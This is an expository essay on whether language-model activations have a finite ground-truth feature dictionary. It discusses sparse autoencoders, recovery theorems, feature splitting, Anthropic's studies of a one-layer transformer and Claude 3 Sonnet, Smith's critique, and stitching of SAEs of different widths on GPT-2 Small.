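# Do language-model activations have a finite ground-truth feature dictionary?

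## What a finite ground-truth dictionary would be

Dictionary learning is a family of methods that describe data as sums of a few items from a fixed list. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced the idea in the 1990s for small patches of natural images, and the items their method learned resembled the edge filters of the visual cortex. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, now apply it to language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of d numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. In GPT-2 Small, d is 768; in larger models it is several thousand. Dictionary learning rebuilds each activation from a few directions on a list called the dictionary, and each direction on the list is called an atom. Researchers hope that each atom will match a feature, meaning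 a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or the token being inside a quotation.

The hope that a learned dictionary will match the true list of features assumes that such a list exists. But when researchers train larger dictionaries on the same activations, they keep finding finer features and new ones, so it remains open whether the true list is finite, or whether there is one at all.

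### Activations as sparse sums

The method rests on two conjectures. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a model represents a property of the input as a direction in activation space, and that the extent of the activation along that direction gives the strength of the property. The second, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents far more features than it has dimensions, which is possible if the directions are nearly perpendicular and few features are present at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats both as unproven. It finds good support for a weak linear hypothesis, that some concepts have a direction, and substantial evidence against a strong one, that all do. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as the superposition hypothesis predicts, but such neurons can also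 arise in networks with enough dimensions for every feature.

A ground-truth dictionary needs something close to the strong version. Written out, the claim is

x = Az + noise

where x is the activation, A is a matrix with d rows and m columns, each column an atom of length one, and z holds m coefficients, of which at most k differ from zero. Every token has its own z. A and m are the same for all tokens. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, illustrate this with a sentence that mentions a muddy footprint and a broken window, where the model has to predict the word "burglary": its activation is then a positive amount of one atom plus a positive amount of another, and a little else. The word "noise" deserves some suspicion here. A language model's computation is essentially deterministic, so the noise can only be whatever part of the activation the list leaves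 out.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for finding A. It is a network with one hidden layer:

z = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Dz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Each hidden unit is a latent, the matching column of D is its atom, and the number of latents is the width. Training lowers the average over tokens of

‖x − x̂‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁, or L1, is the sum of the latent activations and λ sets how heavily training penalises them. The columns of D must keep length one, since otherwise training could shrink the coefficients and lengthen the atoms to match. What researchers would like to penalise is L0, the number of active latents, but L0 has a slope of zero almost everywhere and so gives training nothing to follow. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest latents on each token. The form of the loss given here, with its harmless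 factor of 2, comes from Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*.

### Two senses of "finite"

In one sense the answer is always yes, because any N activations can be scaled to length one and used as the dictionary's atoms. These atoms reconstruct the data perfectly with one active latent per token, but we can't infer anything about the network from that.

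The trivial list still matters in practice because such a list minimizes the loss above if the dictionary is wide enough. Suppose a token contains two features whose atoms are perpendicular, each with coefficient 1. The true dictionary reconstructs the activation with an L1 of 2. A single atom pointing along the sum reconstructs it equally well with a coefficient of √2, about 1.41. By the triangle inequality, the combined atom never has a higher L1, whatever the angle between the two original atoms. Dorrell uses this argument to show that a wide enough dictionary has an optimal solution with one atom per data point, except that points on a common ray from the bias c can share an atom.

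The substantive claim is that m, the number of atoms, stays fixed as N, the number of activations, grows. The same atoms, in new combinations, must reconstruct activations from text not used in training, and m must be a property of the network that doesn't depend on the SAE's width, the penalty λ or the random initialization. Such a dictionary would compress the activations, because a thousand atoms taken three at a time give about 166 million combinations, while the trivial dictionary needs a separate atom for each combination that occurs.

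### What the recovery theorems assume

If data do have this form, when can an algorithm find A from the activations alone? Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, gave one of the first answers for dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. Write μ for the coherence of a dictionary, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms (their paper writes the bound on it as μ/√n, with n for the dimension). Their theorem, in its simplest version, assumes the following:

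- Every atom has length one, and no two atoms have a cosine above μ.
- Each token uses at most k atoms, and each atom occurs with probability of order k/m.
- A non-zero coefficient averages zero and has a size between 1 and some constant C. Once it is settled which coefficients are non-zero, their values are independent.
- Any three atoms occur together at most a constant factor more often than chance would have it.
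- k is at most c · min(m^(2/5), 1/(μ log d)), for a fixed constant c.

Under these conditions, a polynomial-time algorithm returns, with high probability, a dictionary in which every atom is within ε of the corresponding true atom, up to order and sign. It needs on the order of (m²/k²) log m + mk² log m + m log m · log(1/ε) samples. The result still holds if the data contain Gaussian noise, but the algorithm then needs more samples.

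The proof uses an algorithm that compares activations in pairs. If two tokens share no atom, their inner product is a sum of small cross terms, and the low-coherence assumption keeps that sum below one half. A larger inner product therefore means that the tokens share an atom. The algorithm links tokens that pass this check to find overlapping clusters, each containing the tokens that use a given atom. The direction in which a cluster varies most is an estimate of its atom, and a last stage refines these estimates.

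The number of atoms, m, affects the sample size, the sparsity bound and the coherence bound. A longer list makes each atom rarer, so the required sample size grows roughly in proportion to m while m is well below k⁴, and roughly as m² once m is well above it. With 20 active atoms, k⁴ is 160,000. Ignoring constant factors, a list of 16,000 atoms then needs about 70 million tokens, and a list of 32 million needs about 44 trillion. The sparsity bound grows as m^(2/5) and is generous, allowing about 1,000 active atoms for the longer list. A larger m also makes the coherence bound harder to meet, because d dimensions hold only a limited number of nearly perpendicular directions.

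*Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2015) later reduced the sample size to about mk, up to logarithmic factors, for an algorithm close to the one Olshausen and Field had used, but it assumed that m is at most a constant multiple of d. Its procedure for finding a starting dictionary also works when m is unknown. The procedure draws pairs of samples, extracts a candidate direction from each suitable pair, and adds the candidate to a list only if the list has nothing close to it. On data from the model, the procedure eventually stops finding new candidates.

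For SAEs, Chen and colleagues prove what they believe to be the first guarantee of this kind. They assume that coefficients are non-negative, that each token contains at most a constant number of features, and that each feature is reasonably strong when present. They also assume that the feature directions are random Gaussian vectors and that no feature is much rarer than the most common one. The most restrictive assumption is that, among the tokens containing one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is far below 1/√m, where m is the number of features. For 32 million features, that is far fewer than one token in 5,700. Under these assumptions, and with a suitable learning rate, a simplified training method needs only a constant number of steps to learn, with high probability, at least one latent for each feature whose cosine with that feature's true direction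 approaches 1.

The conditions on the SAE's settings, like those on the data, depend on m. Each latent must fire on a share p of tokens that is well above 1/m and well below d/m (a further upper limit applies when d is large). The width must be at least about m · (1/p)^(1/h²), where h measures how large a feature's coefficients get. With three equally strong features per token and p at 1%, the formula gives a width of a million latents per feature. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, three or fewer latents per feature were enough. They attribute the gap to a simplification in the proof, which treats the latents as if they learned independently. The co-occurrence condition matched the experiments much better. With 256 features in 48 dimensions, the share of features the SAE recovered dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or 1/16.

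Another theorem in the same paper does not assume that m is known. Under nearly the same conditions, any dictionary that reproduces the data has at least m atoms, and these fall into m groups, each of which combines into one true atom. The true dictionary is therefore the smallest one that reproduces the data, but larger dictionaries that split its atoms are also valid descriptions.

All of these theorems assume that the data have a dictionary, so none of them is evidence that a language model's activations have one.

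### How many atoms fit in 768 dimensions

Low coherence limits the length of the list, since a space of d dimensions cannot hold endlessly many well-separated directions, but for a fixed coherence bound μ the list can still grow exponentially with d. Suppose each atom has d entries, each set to +1/√d or −1/√d by a coin flip. The cosine between two atoms is then the average of d independent random signs, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, puts the chance that its size exceeds μ at no more than 2·exp(−dμ²/2). A list of m atoms has fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that exceed μ is below m²·exp(−dμ²/2). If m is no larger than exp(dμ²/4), that expectation is below one, so some sequence of coin flips must give a list in which no pair exceeds μ.

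With d = 768 and μ = 0.3 the exponent is 17.28, which allows about 32 million atoms. The same formula gives about 2,200 at μ = 0.2 and about 22 trillion at μ = 0.4. Coin flips achieve these sizes, and better constructions give longer lists. The list must still be finite, because equal caps can be drawn around the atoms on the unit sphere without overlapping, and the sphere has a limited area. For μ = 0.3 that argument gives an upper bound with more than 170 digits, so the coherence limit guarantees a finite list but leaves its size almost entirely open.

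It also limits how many atoms can be active at once. Arora and colleagues recall in their 2013 paper that if an activation is a sum of k atoms from a known dictionary, that decomposition is certain to be unique when k is at most 1/(2μ). At μ = 0.3 that allows one active atom. The learning theorem's own limit, 1/(μ log d), is about a half before the constant, though this is only a rough guide because the theorem is asymptotic. For 20 active atoms, the uniqueness bound requires a coherence of at most 0.025. The squared cosines among m unit vectors in d dimensions average at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), because their matrix of inner products has rank at most d. In 768 dimensions, this makes a coherence of 0.025 impossible for more than about 1,500 atoms. So the worst-case guarantees do not cover the dictionaries people train on language models, which have thousands or millions of atoms and often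 use dozens per token.

Recovery is still possible if the dictionary is known and satisfies a milder condition, the restricted isometry property. A dimension of order k log(m/k) is then enough, which is about 290 for 20 active atoms out of 32 million, ignoring constant factors. The 2013 paper left open how to learn such a dictionary from data.

### Four hypotheses

The theorems assume that features form a flat list of single directions. If activations follow x = Az + noise, with a fixed number m of atoms that occur more or less independently, an SAE of width m could have one latent for each feature, and extra latents would add nothing.

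A fixed, finite list of features can also be hierarchical. "Dog" and "labrador" may both be features, and since every labrador is a dog, "dog" occurs on every token where "labrador" does. This violates the condition of Chen and colleagues as severely as possible.

Alternatively, the entries may be larger than single directions. For instance, the time of year might occupy a circle in a plane, making it one feature with a continuum of values. A feature whose values fill a continuous shape in several dimensions is called a feature manifold. The list of manifolds, or of the subspaces that contain them, could be short and fixed. But each SAE latent is a single direction, so an SAE tiles each manifold with many narrow latents and can always tile it more finely.

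On the remaining hypothesis, there is no fixed list of features, because they keep dividing into finer ones as resolution increases. Dogs divide into breeds, each breed into old and young dogs, and those into dogs in veterinary reports and dogs in novels. If a model represents these finer distinctions more and more faintly, the number of atoms depends on how much error the researcher will accept. A finite network must run out of distinctions eventually, so the question is whether there is a natural stopping point, a width beyond which more atoms abruptly stop being worth adding.

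### Four tests, and how a sparse autoencoder can fail them

If there are m features, the count of distinct features should level off as the SAE's width grows past m, with the surplus latents duplicating others or never firing. The count can keep rising even when the data has a finite dictionary, because the loss favours combined atoms, as in the example of the two perpendicular features. Spare latents then go to combinations, and SAEs do tend to merge features that often occur together. The count can also level off without a finite dictionary, since it may stop rising only because training left many latents dead.

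A true feature should also persist unchanged in a wider dictionary, but hierarchical features may not. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one latent of a smaller SAE. This need not mean that the broad feature was never real, because Dorrell shows that the SAE loss alone produces splitting. If one latent fires only when another does, the two cannot both survive at an optimum unless their atoms coincide. Either a set of mutually exclusive narrow latents replaces the broad one, or the broad latent stops firing on the cases that a narrow latent covers, which is called feature absorption.

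He checked the prediction on an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small. None of the roughly 14 million pairs among 3,700 sufficiently active latents broke the condition on the kind of text used in training. When he ran the same SAE on French Wikipedia, violations appeared, and most were hierarchical. For example, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a grammatical latent for words like "as" was. The loss would therefore prevent parent-and-child pairs on an SAE's own training data whether or not the network represents hierarchies.

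Training runs that differ only in their random starting values can disagree even if a finite ground-truth list exists, because the loss has many local minima. The loss becomes convex, so that every minimum is a global one, only at a width of about N²/2 for N data points, which is 500 billion latents for a million tokens. At any practical width, two runs can settle in different minima. Rare features make disagreement more likely. Chen and colleagues built synthetic data in which half of the 384 features were rarer than the rest. The basic version of their method missed many of the rare features once these occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones, so two runs could each find a different part of the rare half.

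Finally, the reconstruction error should fall to the level of the noise once the width reaches m, and then stay there. With an L1 penalty, it cannot. Suppose a token contains one feature with coefficient a, and the dictionary contains exactly the right atom. Training minimises (a − z)² + 2λz, and the minimum is at z = a − λ, so the reconstruction falls short by λ. A feature weaker than λ disappears from the reconstruction. With two perpendicular features on the token, the shortfall grows to λ√2. Dorrell proves that a further latent can lower the loss whenever some token has an error above λ, so once two such features occur together, a wider SAE can lower its loss by abandoning the true dictionary. SAEs that keep the K largest latents avoid the penalty but, like L1 SAEs, can get the coefficients wrong even when every atom is right, because they compute them with one matrix multiplication and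 a threshold. Classical dictionary learning instead searches for the best coefficients for each data point.

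## A one-layer transformer and Claude 3 Sonnet: dictionaries of 512 to 34 million features

If a language model has a fixed list of features, a wide enough SAE should stop finding new ones. In two studies published in 2023 and 2024, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained SAEs of several widths, each study using one model's activations. The widths ranged from 512 latents to about 34 million across the two studies, and new latents with a recognisable meaning kept appearing as the SAEs got wider. Both studies call every latent a "feature", which assumes part of what is in dispute.

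### One latent for base64, then three

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 100 billion tokens of text. The layer includes a block of 512 neurons, and an activation in this study is the list of those neurons' outputs for one token. A small model was appealing partly because it probably had fewer "true features" than a large one, so a dictionary of feasible size might cover them all. The team trained SAEs on 8 billion activations, with widths from 512 (one latent per neuron) to 131,072, and kept the sparsity penalty the same across the main series.

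Their best-known example is base64, a way of writing any data, such as an image attached to an email, as a string of letters, digits and a couple of symbols. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for it, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, which together covered the same tokens, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

One of the three fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. Both raise the probability of much the same next tokens, but the digit latent gives far less weight to further digits. The likely cause is that the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token, so the token after a lone digit is probably not a digit. The third latent was harder to explain. It responds strongly to the string ICAgICAg, which is base64 for six spaces. Bricken and colleagues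 then decoded the strings that most strongly activated each latent. Those for the third contained stretches of ASCII, the standard code for plain text, while those for the letter and digit latents contained none.

"Towards Monosemanticity" called this feature splitting and gave reason to think that the distinctions came from the network and not only from the SAE. An SAE trains on activations alone, not on the network's predictions, so nothing in its training would push the digit latent towards a sensible effect on the next token. Since the effect does match how the tokenizer splits text, the network must treat lone digits differently. But the network need not have three base64 atoms, because one direction for base64 and another for "this token is a lone digit" could have the same effect when added together.

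In the same study, 168 of the 4,096 latents never fired on 100 million tokens and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million, which leaves 3,636 in regular use. To test how much of the network's behaviour the dictionary captured, the researchers replaced the neurons' outputs with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the network predicted text. The reconstruction kept 79% of the benefit that the neurons provide. With 131,072 latents it kept 94.5%, so 32 times as many latents closed about three quarters of the remaining gap. The researchers expected a long tail, in which each further gain would take more latents than the last.

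### Matching latents across widths

Saying that three latents "come from" one requires a way to compare latents from different SAEs. To compare a latent in a narrow SAE with one in a wider SAE, Bricken and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the two latents' activations, first on only the tokens where one latent fires and then on only the tokens where the other fires. They called the larger value the masked cosine similarity.

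The masked cosine keeps the larger result because, after splitting, a narrow latent may fire on only some of the tokens where a broad one does. Suppose a broad latent fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens and a narrow one fires with strength 1 on ten of those. Their plain cosine over the 100 tokens is 10/√(100 × 10), or 0.32, which makes them look only loosely related. Over the ten tokens where both fire, the cosine is 1, and the masked version keeps that score.

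The researchers linked two latents when their masked cosine passed about 0.4, a threshold chosen to keep the graph small enough to look at. This measure tends to be high for latents that fire often. If all activations have equal strength, a latent that fires on a share p of tokens has a masked cosine of about √p with an unrelated narrow latent, so one that fires on more than 16% of tokens would link to almost everything. The links are useful for tracing a family by eye, but the number of unlinked latents is not a reliable count of new features.

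One family they traced this way starts with three latents for technical writing in the 512-latent SAE. In wider SAEs these are replaced by latents for particular fields, and for "the" as opposed to "a". The latent for "the" in mathematical prose raises the probability of words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a descendant for machine-learning text does the same for "dataset" and "classifier". The graph isn't a tree, because latents sometimes both split and merge between one width and the next. A strict hierarchy with one parent per feature wouldn't easily explain the merges, but a looser one would produce them, since guide dogs, for instance, belong under both dogs and aids for blind people.

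From this they conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features" that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary's size were unlimited. On this view, the true features often come in clusters, because features that call for similar predictions need similar effects on the 512 neurons, so the network gives them similar directions. An SAE with too few latents covers each cluster with one or a few broad latents, and a wider SAE separates the individual features. The exact width therefore matters less than one might fear, since a narrow dictionary is a fair summary of a wide one. The conjecture would also explain some odd latents in the narrow SAE that fired on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. In wider SAEs these split into many "P" latents for different contexts.

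The conjecture fits the base64 case well, but the recovery theorems assume low coherence, and tight clusters violate that assumption where features split. The conjecture also can't be literally true at unlimited dictionary size for SAEs with an L1 penalty, because at the extreme the trivial dictionary has the lowest loss. It needs a range of widths, large enough to resolve every cluster and far smaller than the number of data points, in which the dictionary stops changing. Bricken and colleagues did not claim to have reached such a range, and they stayed neutral on whether networks are fundamentally composed of features or features are only a convenient description.

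### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., May 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The activations came from the middle of the network, in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. The three SAEs used the same sparsity penalty. Each averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

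| SAE | Width | Latents that never fired in 10 million tokens | Live latents (width less dead) | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million | 11 |

Researchers call a latent dead if it never fires on a large sample. As the SAE width grew 32-fold, the number of live latents grew only about elevenfold. The SAEs may have been running out of features to find, but Templeton and colleagues expected that better training might reduce the number of dead latents. Their results support the training explanation, because many things Sonnet knows about had no latent in the 34M SAE, even though some 22 million of its latents were dead.

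The share of dead latents also depends on sample size. A latent for something that appears on one token in 11.7 million would fire 0.85 times on average in 10 million tokens, with about a two in five chance of not firing at all. Some of the "dead" latents may therefore be working latents for rare things. Bricken and colleagues had used a sample ten times as large.

The latents for San Francisco are the clearest case of splitting at this scale. The 1M SAE has one, and the 34M SAE has eleven finer-grained ones whose directions lie close to it. Other latents in the larger SAEs have no such counterpart in the 1M SAE. The 4M and 34M SAEs contain a group of earthquake latents in the same neighbourhood of the dictionary, but the nearest latents in the 1M SAE are unrelated to earthquakes. These comparisons relied on looking at neighbours on a map, while later work on GPT-2 Small used a measurement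 instead.

### How rare a concept can be

The same researchers found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs in the 34M SAE, although Sonnet can list all the boroughs when asked and can name dozens of streets in many of them. They concluded that the model contains many more features than they had found.

To see what determines whether a concept gets a latent, "Scaling Monosemanticity" uses 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables). Sonnet was given a short phrase ending in each name, and the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token were recorded. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each latent from the texts that activate it, and a person judged whether any explanation picked out the concept specifically. The paper estimates each name's frequency by searching a sample similar to the SAE's training text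 for the name with a space on each side. This is crude for an element such as lead, because the search also counts other uses of the word.

An element's frequency in text closely predicted whether it had a latent. Elements that people often write about almost always had one and obscure ones did not, and the wider SAEs had latents for rarer names. In all three SAEs, the frequency at which a name had an even chance of having its own latent was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live latents. Rescaling the frequencies by N made the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincide.

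The 1M SAE has an even chance of having a latent for a name that occurs about once in a million tokens, and the 34M SAE for one that occurs about once in 12 million. A village whose name occurs once in 100 million tokens is about eight times rarer than that, and an even chance of a latent for it requires about 100 million live latents. If 35% of latents stay alive, as in the 34M SAE, the dictionary needs to be about 290 million wide. If the live share keeps falling as it did between the 4M and 34M SAEs, the width needed is closer to 700 million. The SAE would also need more training text. If a concept has to appear a thousand times for the SAE to learn it, the village alone requires 100 billion tokens. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, which would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. For activations of 4,000 numbers,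 the encoder and decoder of such an SAE would hold 8 trillion parameters.

The activations may still contain information about the village, because several broader latents can together identify a specific thing. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which could be identified by a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State. If the network represents the city that way, a dedicated latent for it would not correspond to anything in the true dictionary.

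The threshold may reflect how SAEs are trained more than how Sonnet represents concepts. A latent lowers the loss only on the tokens where it fires, so a latent for a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens has to reduce the error on that token enormously to be worth having. A twelfth latent for San Francisco would reduce the error only a little each time, but it would fire far more often. That would explain how an SAE can have eleven latents for San Francisco and none for two fifths of London's boroughs. Sonnet may also represent rare concepts less distinctly. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the researchers trained the SAEs on text very similar to Sonnet's training data, so a name that is rare in one is rare in the other.

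### Narrower dictionaries since 2024

Two large sets of SAEs from 2025 and 2026 don't extend the curve. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, a collection of SAEs and related models for the Gemma 3 family, which ranges from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports SAEs with between 16,000 and a million latents. The million-wide ones exist only for the residual stream at four layers of each model, and the SAEs that cover every layer stop at 256,000. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends a width of 262,000 for most users, with 30 to 60 latents active per token.

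*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The millions in the title are a total across many SAEs, each with only 16,000 or 65,000 latents, far fewer than the 34M SAE. The smallest model has 28 layers, and training SAEs of both widths at three places in each layer gives nearly seven million latents at a single sparsity setting. Such a total is a poor guide to the number of distinct features. When McDougall and colleagues pooled latents from SAEs at different layers of Gemma 3, they found redundant ones that represented roughly the same concept at several layers, and they had to devise a way to remove them.

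He and colleagues also compare the widths of several open collections. Llama Scope goes up to 128,000 latents and Qwen-Scope up to 80,000. They list Gemma Scope 2 at up to 256,000, but its own technical paper gives a million. The widest dictionary in these collections therefore has about a thirtieth as many latents as Anthropic's widest of 2024. If the relation between frequency and width that Anthropic measured in Sonnet also held for Gemma 3, an SAE with a million latents, none of them dead, would have a 50% chance of containing a latent for a name that occurs about once in a million tokens, and a lower chance for rarer names.

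Extra width doesn't always help. For the attention output of each layer, He and colleagues found that SAEs with 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less consistently than SAEs with 16,000 latents and the same number active. They suspect that splitting broke stable latents into less reliable ones, but they did not test this.

### What a growing count can show

The earthquake latents and the rarer elements prove that the 1M SAE missed things that the activations contain. But an SAE that uses latents for subdivisions, like the San Francisco latents, can miss features even when it has more latents than the true list has entries. These omissions therefore don't establish that the list, if there is one, has well over a million entries.

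These results don't imply an endless list of features either. Templeton and colleagues speculate that the link between frequency and width is related to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is about 1/n times as frequent as the most common one. If an SAE's N live latents represented the N most common features, the rarest of those would have a frequency proportional to 1/N, which is roughly what they measured.

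Now suppose that the network has exactly M features, that their frequencies follow Zipf's law, and that an SAE finds the N most common. Of all the occurrences of features in text, the SAE covers a share equal to

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M).

If M were one billion, the live latents of the 1M SAE would cover 68% of occurrences and those of the 34M SAE 79%. If M were 100 billion, the figures would be 56% and 65%. Coverage rises by about 11 percentage points for every tenfold increase in live latents when M is one billion, and by about 9 when M is 100 billion, and it continues at that rate until N reaches M. An infinite list whose frequencies fell only slightly faster than Zipf's law would give similar coverage at these widths. Nobody can compute these shares for a real model because M is unknown, but the calculation shows that the first 12 million latents would provide little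 evidence of where the list ends, or whether it does.

Feature splitting is just as ambiguous. It would occur if a wide SAE separated a cluster of true features, as Bricken and colleagues conjecture, or if the SAE tiled a feature manifold.

### Smith's objection

In *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024), an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who was training SAEs himself, argued against the idea behind cataloguing features. The strong hypothesis holds that a network computes entirely with atoms, each standing for one understandable concept, so a long enough catalogue would describe the network completely.

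Part of his case is a doubt that the world divides into simple concepts. He asks whether "dog" is simple or a compound of all the breeds, and, if "dog" and "greyhound" are both simple, whether one is simpler than the other. This is only a weak objection to a ground-truth dictionary, because a network could use a definite list of directions even if no English word corresponded neatly to any of them.

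His argument about combinations bears more directly on the counts. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with six atoms, three for colours and three for shapes. A large enough SAE can instead learn nine latents, one for each coloured shape. Something like this may have happened in the one-layer transformer. Bricken and colleagues report that the narrow SAEs tended to have latents for a token in any context or for a context as a whole, while the wide ones had latents for a token in a particular context, including more than a hundred for the word "the" in the second-widest SAE of the main series. They remark that such latents may form a two-dimensional family, indexed by token and context. If the network simply adds a token vector to a context vector, then a hundred tokens and a hundred contexts need only 200 atoms, but an SAE that keeps growing will approach 10,000 latents, one for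 each pair. In that case the count would grow because the SAE was learning more combinations of the same atoms.

He also disputes the inference from the boroughs, which assumes that any fact a model can state must be present as an atom. A system can behave as if it knew a rule without storing the rule anywhere. A chess program that picks a move after a deep search may have no variable that holds the reason the move is better. Sonnet's ability to list all the boroughs could likewise come from many small computations, without a direction for each borough at the middle layer. In that case, the missing 40% would not be evidence of undiscovered atoms.

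The best reply to all this is evidence that the latents aren't arbitrary. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer transformer from different random starting values and trained an SAE on it. They then matched each of the 4,096 latents in the first model's SAE to the latent in the second model's SAE that fired most similarly. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. They note that one would expect this if models literally represented a finite, discrete set of features. They also trained an SAE on a copy of the network with shuffled weights. It had many latents for single tokens, and they could make little sense of the others, so the statistics of the text alone don't seem to produce latents like the one for encoded ASCII.

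In the comments on Smith's essay, one reader added a theoretical reason to expect directions. When a network has to make a yes-or-no decision about a property, there is a direction perpendicular to the boundary between yes and no. If the property also combines freely with others, there is an advantage to representing it in its own part of the space.

The match between the two dictionaries is good evidence that SAEs don't make their latents up, but weaker evidence that the list of features is finite. The two transformers had the same architecture and training text, and the same method produced both dictionaries. If that method turns sums of token and context vectors into combined latents, it will do so in both models, and the combined latents will match. The combined latents themselves are easier to defend. The neurons in the one-layer transformer are the part of the network that computes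 non-linear combinations of its inputs, so the activation for "the" in a machine-learning text need not equal a "the" vector plus a "machine learning" vector. When it doesn't, the combined latent represents something the network computed.

Smith's criticism became firmer over time. In the comments he wrote that the strong hypothesis seems to predict a set of ground-truth features on which a wide enough SAE should converge, perhaps with an abrupt change in the scaling curves, and that to his knowledge nobody had found evidence of this even in toy models. In a later review of his own essay he said that "is wrong" would have suited the title better than "could be wrong". The argument he then considered fatal is that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must also understand the feature. By his own account, this applies only to versions of the hypothesis in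 which every atom has a readable meaning. He finds it more defensible to claim that atoms are the network's internal format, whatever they mean, though he doubts that too. A ground-truth dictionary requires only this weaker claim.

He and his critics do agree that what the network does with a direction matters more than which texts activate it. This suggests a rule for when a split is real: two latents count as two features if later parts of the network treat them differently. The digit and letter latents for base64 meet this rule because they lead to different predictions. For the eleven San Francisco latents, researchers would need to check whether Sonnet's later layers respond differently to each. The rule still needs a cutoff, because later layers respond at least slightly to almost any change in an activation, so the number of features would depend on where the researcher sets that cutoff.

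## GPT-2 Small: which features of a larger dictionary are new

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of different widths by moving latents from one SAE into another and checking whether the reconstruction improved. They wanted to know whether some width gives a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). A ground-truth dictionary would have all three properties.

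### Eight widths on one layer

The team trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. Each SAE was trained on 300 million tokens of web text with the same sparsity penalty, and each was twice as wide as the one before. The error below is the mean squared error of the reconstruction.

| Width | L0 | Error | Fall in error from the previous width |
|---|---|---|---|
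| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 18% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 15% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 14% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 11% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 9% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 9% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 5% |

Each doubling of the dictionary's width helps, but the gain shrinks from 0.50 at the first doubling to 0.07 at the last. Some of the early gain comes from extra active latents, because L0 rises from 35 to 44 over the first four widths. After that L0 stays between 42 and 44, so the later gains are nearly all due to width. The last gain slightly overstates the effect of width, because L0 also rose by 1.5.

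### Adding one latent at a time

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum over its active latents plus a constant vector, so a latent from another SAE is easy to add. The added latent computes its activation from the same input with its own encoder weights, and its atom joins the sum. Leask and colleagues call this stitching. They average the two SAEs' constant vectors, which are almost identical, and retrain nothing.

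Suppose a token contains a feature with coefficient 1. If the narrow SAE lacks the feature, adding the larger SAE's latent for it reduces the squared error on that feature from 1 to 0. If the narrow SAE already reconstructs the feature, the sum contains it twice and the error rises from 0 to 1. The change in error therefore shows whether a latent represents something the narrow SAE lacks.

Testing every combination of latents is infeasible, so the paper sorts the wider SAE's latents by cosine similarity. A latent counts as novel if the highest cosine similarity between its atom and any atom in the narrower SAE is below 0.7, and as a reconstruction latent if it is above 0.7.

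One novel latent in the SAE with 1,536 latents fires on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latent in the SAE with 768 latents fires on words like "suggest" and "note", and the cosine similarity between the two is only 0.35. By contrast, the larger SAE's latent for the word "with" has a counterpart in the smaller SAE with a cosine similarity of 0.99. On tokens where the "make sure" latent fires, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other tokens, and the larger SAE's is 0.29 higher.

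In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post on the same experiments, Bussmann and Leask added each of the 1,536 latents to the narrow SAE by itself. Of the 657 novel latents, 628 lowered the error and 29 raised it. Of the 879 reconstruction latents, 598 raised it and 281 lowered it. The cosine agrees with this error test for 80% of the latents, so it is a good but imperfect guide. Some of the 281 may be near-duplicates of latents already in the narrow SAE. The L1 penalty makes every reconstruction slightly too weak, so a second copy of a weak feature can compensate and lower the error.

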